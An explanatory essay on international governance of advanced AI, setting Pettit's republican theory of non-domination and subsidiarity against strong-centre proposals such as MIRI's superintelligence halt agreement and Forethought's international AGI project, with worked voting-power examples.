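# Governing transformative technology without a dominant centre: pacts among equal states, subsidiarity and the argument against domination

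## What domination, confederation and subsidiarity mean

If a technology could give its first owner lasting power over everyone else, authority over it might be given to a single state, a common body above the states, or several jurisdictions of roughly equal standing that check one another. Political theorists have argued for centuries over which of these should hold power, mostly with armies, trade and taxes in mind, and much of the present debate about technology uses their vocabulary.

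Artificial intelligence raises the question of domination now because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Few other countries have the compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) to follow them. Some researchers expect this work to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that reached superintelligence well before the others might be able to dictate to them, and they might be unable to catch up.

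### Power over others

Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. Non-domination means that no one holds such unchecked power over you. A standard example, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), is a slaver who chooses not to interfere with the people he has enslaved. They are still dominated because he could start interfering whenever he liked, even though they would count as free if freedom were only the absence of interference.

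The philosopher Philip Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, gives a political version of the case, in which a people live under a benevolent colonial government. Its laws may protect them from one another quite well. But the government could choose to serve them badly, and they have no way to stop it.

The power to interfere amounts to domination only if it is "unchecked". Under an earlier definition of Pettit's, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* treats as seminal, one agent dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. A tax office in a country with working courts and elections interferes with people all the time, but it need not dominate them, because they can control the terms on which it acts. Domination also comes in degrees, and a person can be dominated without anyone having total power.

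The dominator does not have to be a state. Pettit lists stronger states, multinational corporations and terrorist networks among the agents that might hold such power over a people, along with bodies that states set up by treaty, such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. So a common body that states created to stop one state from dominating the rest could come to dominate them itself.

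In the study of relations between states, anarchy means only that no authority stands above the states, and it is compatible with long periods of peace and order. The usual example is the European order that followed the Westphalian treaties of the seventeenth century, under which, as Pettit describes it, princes could do more or less as they liked inside their own borders. In a hierarchy, by contrast, one power gives orders and the others must obey. For example, when Britain went to war with Germany in September 1939, the British viceroy declared India at war as well, without consulting India's political leaders.

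A hegemon is a state strong enough to set terms for others, even if they remain formally independent. Athens became one inside the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities against Persia that began in 478 BC. Most of the allies came to pay tribute while Athens commanded the fleet, and when the island of Naxos tried to leave, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. A hegemon can therefore exist under anarchy, where no state has a lawful superior, if the other states cannot safely refuse it. In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney (1995) denied that anarchy and hierarchy are the only choices, and called an order held together by mutual restraints "negarchy".

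### Confederation and federation

A confederation is a union of states that keep their sovereignty and act together through common bodies they have agreed on. In a federation, a central government and the member units each have their own authority over citizens. The United States was a confederation under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 (National Archives, *Articles of Confederation (1777)*), and became a federation in 1789, when the present Constitution replaced them.

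Four points separate the two forms. The table gives the typical case; real unions often depart from it.

| | Confederation | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can tax | The members, which then pay into a common fund | The centre and the members, each for itself |
| Who can coerce | The members; the centre has to ask them | The centre and the members, each through its own courts and officers |
| Whom central law binds | Member governments | Citizens directly, as well as member governments |
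| Whether members may leave | Usually yes | Usually not by their own decision alone |

*Federalism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that members of a confederation can veto many central decisions and that they delegate authority to the centre without ceding it permanently. A union can be a confederation without having all of these features.

The American case shows how the powers to tax, coerce and legislate depend on one another. Under Article VIII of the Articles of Confederation, the states were to fill a common treasury in proportion to the value of their land and buildings, but only their own legislatures could levy the taxes. In *The Federalist 15* (1787), Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius, traced the problem to the principle of making laws for states rather than for the individuals who live in them. Congress could ask the states for as many men and as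 much money as it wished, but it could raise neither from citizens directly, so its resolutions, though binding on the states in theory, were only recommendations in practice.

Hamilton then argued that a law needs a penalty, imposed by either a court or an army. A court can punish a person, but forcing a government to comply ultimately requires soldiers, so in a union whose laws apply only to governments, "every breach of the laws must involve a state of war". Hamilton was campaigning for the new Constitution and had a strong reason to make the old one look bad, but his distinction between laws addressed to governments and laws addressed to persons does not depend on his side of that campaign.

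The Articles set out an elaborate procedure for disputes between states. If two states could not agree on judges for a boundary dispute, Congress named three people from every state, the parties took turns striking names until thirteen remained, and a panel of seven to nine was drawn by lot. The panel's judgment was final. But, as the National Constitution Center's *Articles of Confederation* explains, the union had no separate executive or judicial branch, and the Articles gave Congress no way to make a losing state comply.

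The labels "confederation" and "federation" are least reliable as guides to whether a member may leave. Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation made the American union "perpetual" and required every state legislature to agree to any amendment. European writers had already disagreed about secession. Montesquieu, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, wanted the members of a confederate republic to keep the right to secede, while Rousseau, discussing a plan for a union of European powers, thought secession would have to be illegal. In a federation, the usual obstacle to leaving is the constitution, which neither a member nor the centre can change alone. Even so, it took a civil war to settle whether an American state could leave.

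The European Union combines features from both columns of the table. Many of its laws bind people and firms directly, as in a federation. But it relies on its members' police and courts for most enforcement and gets most of its money from their contributions, and members may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Many scholars would still class it as a confederation with several federal features.

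### Deciding at which level to decide

Neither form of union determines which matters belong at the common level. Most treaties and constitutions settle that to some extent with a fixed list. Article II of the American Articles of Confederation left each state every power it had not expressly delegated, and Article 5 in *Title I Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union does the same for the Union's members. But a list does not settle which level should act when both have the power to do so.

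Subsidiarity is the principle that a matter should be decided at the lowest level able to handle it, with the burden of proof on whoever would move it up. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, describes it as a rebuttable presumption that a task stays with the more local unit unless a more central body would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. One could instead start from a presumption in favour of the centre, or hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in it. Follesdal also points out that subsidiarity gives useful guidance only once the objectives are settled. Two people who agree on the principle but want different things from a policy can assign the same decision to different levels.

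The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* lists three conditions that European Union law sets for action under the principle: the matter must lie outside the areas where the Union alone may act, the member states must be unable to achieve the aim well enough themselves, and the Union must be able to do better because of the scale or effects of the action. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law on these grounds. Each country has two votes, split between the chambers if its parliament has two. If the objections reach a third of all the votes (a quarter in some police and criminal matters), the institution behind the draft must review it.

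Parliaments first reached that threshold in May 2012, when 12 national parliaments or chambers objected to Monti II, a proposal on how to reconcile the right to strike or take other collective action with firms' freedom to do business across borders. The European Commission, the Union's executive, withdrew the proposal but maintained that it had not breached the principle. When parliaments reached the threshold again in 2013 and 2016, the Commission kept its proposals. So although the body that wants to centralise bears the burden of proof, it is also the first judge of whether it has met that burden.

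Subsidiarity assigns each decision to one level of a single hierarchy. Polycentric governance divides authority among several independent bodies whose remits overlap, with no single hierarchy among them. The internet is governed roughly this way. One organisation coordinates domain names, a loose association of engineers writes technical standards, and each national government makes its own law about what people may publish or sell online. A company may have to answer to all of them, though none has authority over the others.

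### Equal in what

In proposals for sharing authority among "equal" states, "equal" can refer to legal status, votes or capability. States have equal legal status when they hold the same rights and duties and none is subordinate to another. They have equal votes when each state's vote counts the same in common decisions. They have equal capability when they have comparable means of getting their way. Those means are wealth and arms and, for AI, also compute and the people who know how to use it.

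The states in the American confederation were equal in status and votes but not in capability. Each kept its sovereignty and cast one vote in Congress, though it could send two to seven delegates. War, treaties, coinage and borrowing needed the assent of nine of the thirteen states. This was an early example of a threshold rule, under which an action needs the consent of at least k of n members. But Virginia had more than ten times as many people as Delaware, and the drafters accounted for such differences by having states contribute money in proportion to the value of their land and soldiers in proportion to their number of white inhabitants.

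Other unions mix the three differently. Members of the United Nations are equal in legal status and have one vote each in the General Assembly, but only the five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto. Malta and Germany each have two votes in the European Union's procedure for subsidiarity objections, though Germany's population is more than a hundred times larger. Even legal status can vary within a union. Canada and India are what the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on federalism calls asymmetric federations, whose member units do not all have the same powers.

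A treaty can give states equal status and equal votes, but not equal capability. Domination depends on what an agent is able to do to others unchecked, so a state with equal legal status and an equal vote may still be dominated by a much stronger neighbour unless something reliably restrains that neighbour.

### Where the main positions part

People who agree that no state or body should dominate the rest still disagree about who should hold authority. Some want a central authority that can make and enforce rules for everyone without waiting for each state to cooperate. Advocates of a confederal pact want states to keep their sovereignty and bind one another through common bodies that no single member controls. Advocates of subsidiarity would leave each decision with the smallest jurisdiction able to handle it, and would require anyone who wants to move it to a higher level to justify the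 change.

They disagree about whether a pact among equals holds once a member has a strong reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply. They also disagree about whether authority divided between several levels can govern a fast-changing technology, or whether it leaves gaps and creates conflicts between rule-makers. Finally, they disagree about whether states can stay close to equal as AI capability becomes concentrated in a few places, and whether equality between states would do much for the people who live in them.

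## Why domination between states is held to be wrong

Philip Pettit argued in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) that a strong state can wrong a weaker one even while leaving it alone. The paper extended the idea of freedom as non-domination from persons to whole peoples, and Pettit has restated the argument several times since. He assumes that the world will stay divided into states, because a state that dissolved itself would only let another take over its territory. He therefore asks how states should treat one another, and leaves open whether a world with no states, or only one, would be better.

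### Pettit's argument, step by step

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody else has the power to interfere in it at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving the person about what the options are.
2. Nobody can have this freedom in every choice, since some choices consist in harming other people. A free person is one whom the law protects in the basic liberties, a set of choices that everyone can exercise at once, such as speech, religion and occupation. The protection is sufficient when people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.
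3. A state strong enough to give this protection could itself dominate its citizens. It does not if they jointly control the terms on which it governs. Someone who loses out, for example because the government builds a prison nearby, can then put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile will.
4. A state that its citizens control in this way represents them. It speaks and acts for them as a people, and its decisions count as theirs.
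5. Outsiders, whether other states, private bodies or international agencies, may have the power to interfere in those decisions at will.
6. If outsiders have that power, the citizens lose part of the control described in step 3, because their state now has to answer to someone else as well.
7. A people is therefore free only if its own state does not dominate it and no outsider dominates that state. States should build an international order that secures this for every people.

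Step 4 treats a state as an agent that can make its own choices. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to buy a medical AI system, and agree to buy it only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but majorities find the system safe and affordable while a majority also refuses to buy it. To act rationally, the cabinet has to notice the conflict and revise one of its answers, and it might end up buying a system that two of its three members would have rejected. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, explains how Pettit and Christian List use cases like this to show that a group's judgements can differ from its members' judgements while still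 depending on them. If so, an outsider can have power over a people's joint decisions without having power over any citizen's private ones.

Pettit objects to one organisation dominating another because of what happens to the people inside, not because he thinks it bad in itself. He still holds this view in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026). The argument therefore depends mostly on step 6. If outside control of a state made no difference to its citizens' control over their own lives, Pettit would not object to it.

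Pettit models the institutions he recommends on domestic law. An international order would define each people's "sovereign liberties", the choices that all peoples can make without anyone's permission. These would not include attacking or coercing other peoples, or taking more than a fair share of common resources such as fish stocks. Pettit expects states to settle the list of liberties through long debate and compromise, and to protect them through international law. Because strong states may have too much influence over global bodies, he also wants weaker states to band together, by region or by common interest. Countries with rich mineral deposits, for instance, could jointly stand up to mining companies they would otherwise compete to attract.

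He also suggests, as a rough test, that such an order works if the representatives of different countries can talk straight with one another. They may bargain hard, but none should have to plead and none should be able to give orders.

### One supplier for every hospital

Suppose a country's hospitals rely on AI models from a single foreign company to read scans, draft clinical notes and schedule operations. The models run on the company's servers abroad. The company has never cut off access or threatened to. On Pettit's account it still dominates the country, because it could withdraw the models at any time and the country could neither stop nor penalize it.

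The company's power extends beyond health policy. Suppose parliament is considering a tax on foreign technology firms. It could once have passed the tax and kept the hospitals running, but now passing it means risking the loss of the software. Pettit describes economic sanctions in the same way, as replacing an option with the same option plus a penalty. Ministers may drop the tax before the company says anything. Gädeke describes a similar case in which a state gives up a plan for free health care because it expects more powerful outsiders to disapprove.

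Pettit would count a company's threat to stop selling as interference, since his examples include a corporation that threatens to move its business elsewhere and an agency that threatens to withhold assistance. One could object that the company would only be withholding a service it never owed. This objection has some force when a firm never starts selling to a country, which is then no worse off than before. It has much less force once the hospitals have scrapped their old systems and retrained their staff around the new one.

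The company's power depends largely on how long the hospitals would need to replace it. Suppose they would need nine months to test another model on their own patients' data, connect it to their records and retrain staff.

If a second supplier already served some of the hospitals, the others might switch in three weeks, so the first company could threaten three weeks of disruption instead of nine months. A second supplier that is only on a list of approved vendors changes little, because the hospitals would still need most of the nine months to switch. A second supplier also doesn't help much if both companies take orders from the same government, which could cut off the country by instructing both.

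The two companies might also act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses when a group that has not formally organised can dominate someone, using Frank Lovett's idea of a "latent team", whose members have solved the problem of coordinating or are about to. Two firms that have matched each other's price rises for years might be a latent team, but firms that would happily take each other's customers probably are not.

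An enforceable contract leaves the hospitals just as dependent, but it makes a cut-off expensive for the company. Its value depends on which court hears the case and what that court can order. Damages paid three years later will not keep a hospital open, but a large deposit that the company forfeits at once might deter it from cutting the hospitals off. The contract also expires, and the company may regain most of its power when it is time to renew.

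A contract gives weaker protection against the company's home government. If that government bans exports of the models, the company may have a legal excuse to stop supplying them. The country's dispute is then with another state, and as Hamilton saw, a court cannot easily compel a state.

The country could instead keep a weaker model running on computers in its own territory, with staff who know how to use it. This fallback need not match the foreign product, as long as it keeps patients safe until the hospitals find a better replacement. It protects the country against both the company and its government, and it does not depend on a rival firm or a foreign court. But the country has to pay for it every year, and it may fail when needed if the staff never practise with it. The chips probably come from abroad too, although a foreign government will usually find it harder to take back installed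 chips than to stop a service.

None of this makes the country self-sufficient, but Pettit's argument requires only that the country be able to pass or reject the tax without first having to guess how the company will react.

### Benevolent hegemons and unaccountable world bodies

Now suppose the supplier is a state that leads the world in AI, offers its models to every country and promises never to exploit their dependence. The promise may be sincere, but if nobody else can enforce it, the other countries are relying on the goodwill of that state's current government and every later one. Pettit raises the same worry about foreign aid. A single benefactor state could make the people it helps dependent on it, so he wants states to give aid jointly and to aim it at restoring the recipient's own institutions.

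The hegemon could meet the objection by accepting real limits on its power. For example, it could submit to a court it does not control, or let other countries hold copies of the models on their own computers. The better these limits worked, the less it would dominate other countries, and the less it would have of the power that made it a hegemon.

Defenders of a single dominant state might reply that it prevents something worse, such as a race to build dangerous systems. Pettit's argument shows that domination is objectionable even while the dominant state behaves well, but it does not settle how much domination people should accept in return for safety.

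Giving the hegemon's power to a world body would not by itself remove the objection. An international agency might license every large AI training run and decide which countries may buy advanced chips. If a small country could neither influence nor challenge its decisions, the agency would dominate it much as the company did. Pettit distinguishes rules that a state has accepted by treaty from rules that outsiders impose on it. He also wants international bodies to act only on standards that all their members can recognise, and warns that otherwise they may dominate those members.

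According to Gädeke, Pettit is fairly optimistic about existing international bodies, since membership is voluntary and both states and campaigning groups can contest what they do. She is more wary. A government that urgently needs a loan from the International Monetary Fund is only formally free to refuse the terms. A member of the imagined chip agency would be in a similar position if leaving meant losing its supply of chips. Some republicans conclude that peoples will be secure only under a global state, but that state would need checks of its own.

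### Peoples whose states do not represent them

Pettit's argument gives full protection only to representative states. In the clearest case, citizens control such a state through elections and other ways of holding it to account. He also allows that a state without democratic procedures may represent its people if it is effective and does not oppress them. A state that oppresses its people, or cannot provide basic services, has no claim of its own against domination. He writes that treating its independence as an ideal would be "madness", because it could license mass murder.

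Gädeke thinks this restriction is a mistake. She finds two possible reasons for it in Pettit's work and rejects both. One is that an oppressed population is only a collection of individuals, not yet a people, so whoever dominates its state dominates only the ruling clique. She replies that the population keeps the power to take over and remake the state. This power is especially important to citizens because they cannot simply leave their state as they might leave a club.

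She imagines a small country, A, under a brutal dictator and dominated by a stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state. But they can do so only as far as B allows, because the revolution has not changed the balance of power between the two countries. The people of A still lack the power to make their state their own, as they did before the revolution. Similarly, in the hospital example, if a dictator signs the contract with the single supplier and a revolution then removes him, the new government still depends on that supplier.

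The other reason is that outside domination might do more good than harm if it curbs an oppressive government. Gädeke replies that even an oppressive state may do useful things for its people, such as keeping the currency stable and enforcing contracts, and that outside powers often work with local oppressors rather than against them. Her more basic objection is that if the stronger state alone decides that the good outweighs the harm, it is already exercising the unchecked power it is trying to justify.

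She also distinguishes domination from interference. Interference is a particular act, which a common institution might authorise and limit. Domination is a continuing relation of power, and nobody can establish it to remove a tyrant and be sure of ending it afterwards. Her own proposal gives every state a protected standing but still lets outsiders act against abuses through institutions that do not dominate anyone.

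Pettit's own texts already contain part of a reply. He agrees that every people has a claim against outside domination, whatever its government is like, but he denies that an oppressive government can make that claim on its own behalf. He also sees practical reasons for treating some unrepresentative states as if they were legitimate. They may come under pressure to honour principles they have endorsed abroad, and their citizens gain international bodies to appeal to. He wants outside help to be multilateral and interventions to rest on widely recognised standards, so he does not give powerful states general permission to act alone.

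That narrows the disagreement considerably but does not end it. Gädeke quotes Pettit as saying that people may "applaud certain exercises of dominating control over illegitimate states". Her question about who decides is a strong objection to that, but a weaker one to intervention by a body with proper checks, which she would accept herself. One difficulty with her proposal is that a dictatorship with full membership of an international body also gets a say there. She suggests making such bodies answer to the public more directly, for example through small panels of citizens, but it is uncertain whether those panels could restrain determined governments.

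The dispute affects who may join a pact on AI and whom the pact protects. On Pettit's view, a group of democracies could protect one another first and treat other states as members only where that helped the people living in them. On Gädeke's view, the democracies could not punish an autocratic government by leaving its country exposed to a dominant supplier, because the people would still depend on the supplier after the government fell.

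### Domination without a dominator

Mark Rigstad objects to Pettit's theory on different grounds. He thinks it defines domination too narrowly, as something identifiable agents impose deliberately or through neglect, and so cannot address the structural sources of domination. He also thinks Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a state can secure its citizens' freedom on its own.

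Suppose the country with the AI-run hospitals now has five competing suppliers and could replace any of them within a week. All five design their models for larger and richer markets. The models work less well in the country's own language, and the companies retire old versions when their biggest customers lose interest, so the hospitals keep having to reorganise their work. The country's health service still follows decisions made for other people, even though no company is trying to control the country and none could do much harm by leaving.

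The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on domination describes a similar argument about work. Someone who owns no land or tools has to find an employer in order to live. Critics of industrial capitalism saw that need itself as a lack of freedom, even before any particular boss had power over the worker. A country with no models or compute of its own may likewise be free to choose its supplier but not to do without one.

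Pettit replies that structures matter because of the power they give to agents. He accepts the term "structural domination" for living under structures that make it easier for others to dominate you, and he says that the way to free people from a dominator will often be to change the structure first. This reply works well for the worker, whose lack of property leads to dependence on some employer, and for a country that has to choose between a few powerful suppliers, any of which could exploit it once it had signed.

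It deals less well with the five weak competitors, because that structure does not seem to give anyone control over the country. Pettit could say that the country suffers from unfairness or bad luck, which may be serious without being domination. A narrow definition avoids what theorists call "cheap domination", where the word covers so much of ordinary social life that nobody could escape being dominated. If every market pressure counted, the rich countries buying from those companies would be dominated too, and the term would no longer distinguish the case of the single supplier.

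In her later paper *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke defends a structural account of domination. She calls it misleading to explain domination purely through the dealings between two agents, even when one of them has a gun. She argues that one person's power over another is domination only if a wider system of beliefs and practices authorises it. Applied to states, this view would mean examining the rules and customs that determine whose needs count, as well as the strength of particular powers.

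The two views would support some of the same policies. A court or a contract would do little for the hospitals, because the five weak competitors are not making a threat that could be deterred. A group of small countries could do more by buying jointly or by paying for models in their own languages. Pettit's theory can support that, since he wants weaker states to combine and an international order to give peoples resources as well as protection. But Rigstad's objection still applies to the diagnosis, because Pettit would have to justify the help without saying anyone dominates those countries.

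## The case for a strong centre

People who favour a strong centre start from dangers such as a laboratory mistake on one continent, which could destroy a country on another even if nobody dominates it. Most of them accept, with Pettit, that unchecked power over others is bad. But they expect a world of equal states to act too slowly and leave too many gaps when one failure could harm everybody, and some doubt that it would prevent domination either.

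### One builder is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general argument in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because building one takes rare materials and a large industry. If people could have made a bomb from glass, metal and an electric current, Bostrom argued, some of them would have used it on cities, and ordinary policing could not have stopped them all.

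Bostrom called the present order the "semi-anarchic default condition". In it, states cannot reliably stop small groups on their own territory from doing what almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to stop a state from doing the same. Enough people also have strange or vicious motives that somebody will probably do whatever becomes possible. He hypothesised that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves this condition. Leaving it would require very effective policing and a form of global governance able to overrule states. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he warned that the same powers could entrench a despotism.

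Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. They argue that a halt must cover all countries because one builder anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

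The risk therefore depends heavily on how many states could build such a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each state able to build one has a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one state builds it within a decade is then about 18% with two such states and about 87% with twenty. This assumes that the states choose independently, which they would not, but fewer possible builders would still usually mean less risk.

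Equal states also have a reason to leave restraint to others. In a simple example with ten states, each state that stops building the technology loses 3 units of income but gives all ten, itself included, extra safety worth 1 unit each. If all ten stop, each is better off by 7. But a single state that carries on keeps 3 units of income and loses only 1 unit of safety. A central authority could change that choice with any penalty above 2. The incentive to stop is even weaker when one builder is enough to ruin everyone, because a state that expects another to go ahead gains no safety from its own restraint. Scher and colleagues mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

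Vetoes make a group of equals slow. If every member has a veto and a 95% chance of accepting a given rule change, a body of two will pass it about 90% of the time, and a body of 27, the size of the European Union, only about 25% of the time. Real governments would do better than this because they bargain until they find something everyone can accept, but bargaining takes time.

These arguments make a good case for central control of dangers that one actor could cause and nobody could undo, but a much weaker one where countries can contain or repair the damage, as with most fraud. A central authority could also make the fatal mistake itself. In the example above, a single authority with the same 1% annual risk would still have nearly a 10% chance of disaster over a decade, and there might be no outside critic strong enough to stop it.

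### From non-domination to a global state

Under Bostrom's argument, people would give up some freedom for safety. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues that a strong centre is necessary for freedom itself. He uses Pettit's definition of domination and considers two ways to stop strong states from dominating weak ones: making states equal enough to defend themselves ("reciprocal power") or putting an authority above them.

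Reciprocal power seems easier because it needs no new government. Wood discusses an old proposal to build forts in mountain passes, which can protect a country but cannot invade another. If every state had defences like that, none could conquer its neighbours. But modern states would also keep tanks and aircraft, and might use them more freely once they felt safe at home. Much of the technology for defending computer networks can also be used to attack them.

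Even perfect military defences would leave economic pressure in place. A rich country could threaten an embargo, or its companies could make small countries bid against one another for a factory. To equalise economic power, somebody would have to break up the large states, probably against their inhabitants' wishes. Wood concludes that reciprocal power is self-defeating, because achieving it would require dominating whole peoples.

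He then considers Immanuel Kant's proposal for a voluntary league, supposing that all states belong to it, believe in republican freedom and behave accordingly. Even then, members may leave when they like, and none may coerce another. The weaker members therefore depend on the stronger ones continuing to behave well, like the slave in the standard example whose master happens to leave him alone.

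The remaining option is a global state, and Wood wants one with limited powers. It would give all member states the same rights against one another and enforce them with its own armed forces. It would raise enough tax to guarantee that no country is so poor it has to accept whatever terms it can get. Its citizens need not elect it, but members and their peoples must be able to contest its decisions through courts, the press and public protest. Everything else would stay with the members. Wood suggests starting with a group such as the NATO countries, which do not fear invasion by one another. Small neighbours would then want to join to have a say over such a large power next door.

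Wood's objection to the league also applies to his global state. Good behaviour did not count in the league's favour because nobody could compel it, and it is hard to see who could compel a body that commands the armies. Wood's answer to who watches the watchmen is "those being watched", but if the global state ignored a court, its members would no longer have the forces to make it comply. Republicans accept this arrangement inside a single country, so the objection is not fatal. But people can flee a bad national government and other governments can put pressure on it, while neither check would exist against a state that covered the world.

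Wood cites the early United States as a model but concedes that its states later lost much of their autonomy. He also doubts whether superpowers would join, since they would lose the most. Without them, his global state would be one more great power. His criticism of the league is harder to answer than his case for a global state.

### A project with a majority shareholder

Proposals for governing AI usually try to work with the superpowers. One example is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The note's author expects many of the details to be wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

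The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, which should make it easier for China to join later. Forethought admits that such a small group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

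Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Its monopoly is meant to give it time to slow down when development becomes dangerous. Countries outside the project that obeyed the limit would get cheap access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

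Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds. Forethought defends the American majority on the grounds that the United States would not join without it.

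A smaller example shows how much a two-thirds rule restrains a majority shareholder. Suppose member A has 52% of the votes, and B, C and D have 16% each. The Banzhaf index measures how often each member's vote is decisive. The calculation covers every combination of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member counts once for each combination that would fall short without it, and its index is its share of the total count.

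With a two-thirds rule, seven combinations can pass a proposal, each consisting of A and at least one of the others. A is decisive in all seven, while B, C and D are each decisive only as A's sole partner. A therefore holds seven of the ten decisive positions, and the others hold one each.

| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | A's index | Index of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes | A, alone or with anyone | 100% | 0% each |
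| Two-thirds of the votes | A with at least one other | 70% | 10% each |
| Two-thirds of the votes and three of the four members | A with at least two others | 40% | 20% each |
| Two-thirds of the votes, with B, C and D always voting together | A with all three | 50% | 50% for the three together |

The two-thirds rule stops A from acting alone, but A needs only one partner and can choose whichever asks for least, much as Wood's companies play small countries off against one another. B, C and D can gain more influence by voting as a bloc, provided A cannot tempt one of them away. Requiring the consent of three members has a similar effect and does not depend on B, C and D staying loyal to one another.

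A keeps its veto under every rule in the table, because the other three have only 48% of the votes. The veto does little harm when the others mainly fear rash action, but a lot when they want to restrain A itself. Forethought's draft treaty counts enforcement and amendments as major decisions, so the United States could block both a penalty against itself and any change to the voting shares.

The index also treats every combination of members as equally likely. If B relied on A for its defence and always voted with it, the two would together have 68% of the votes, and C and D would have no influence.

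In Forethought's proposal, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision. The main text also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which means at least five besides the United States. The draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States could win a major vote with the support of later members even if all eight other founders opposed it.

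Companies could buy shares in the project but could not vote. If the rules counted only voting shares, the United States, with 52% of all shares, would have more than 52% of the vote. It would reach exactly two-thirds (52 of 78) once 22% of all shares had no vote.

Voting rules also do little if a member can ignore the result. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, which might seize it once AGI existed. Forethought therefore wants all the founders to have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless six of the nine agreed. If these measures worked, they would restrain the United States more than the votes would.

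Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, the international consortium set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat also began with a small group and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with about 61% of the votes. The United States gave up this majority in negotiations for a permanent agreement, which replaced the first arrangements in 1973. The agreement limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board and allowed a decision to pass over the largest investors' objections if all but three of the governors supported it.

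Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But in the early 1970s the United States still needed its partners, because an international satellite call needs a ground station at the other end. A country that already had AGI might need its partners far less, and so would have little reason to give up its majority.

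### Two governments with a veto

Scher and colleagues want a strong centre to stop AGI and superintelligence, at least until people know how to build them safely. Any state could join their agreement, but it would be run by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. Other states might join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten some limits for up to thirty days.

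The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Limits on computing power would not be enough for long, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 a little over four years from now, and its builders would no longer have to report it. The agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods too. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers,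 protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services, so a centre that started by counting chips would also end up monitoring thousands of scientists. Scher and colleagues regret having to restrict research, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective.

Under the enforcement scheme in MIRI's *Summary*, a state accused of a violation would have five days to answer. The council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also act against anyone if there was credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence. In an emergency, or once other means had failed, this could include targeted cyber or military attacks, which the council would review. A state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it would be unable to build superintelligence afterwards.

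At first, the United States and China would each have a Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, of 50% on the council, and every other country would have none. The council also needs consensus to find a violation, so neither could be found in violation without voting against itself. The council would be a strong central authority over every other country, but a pact of equals between the United States and China, held together by mutual inspection and the threat of retaliation.

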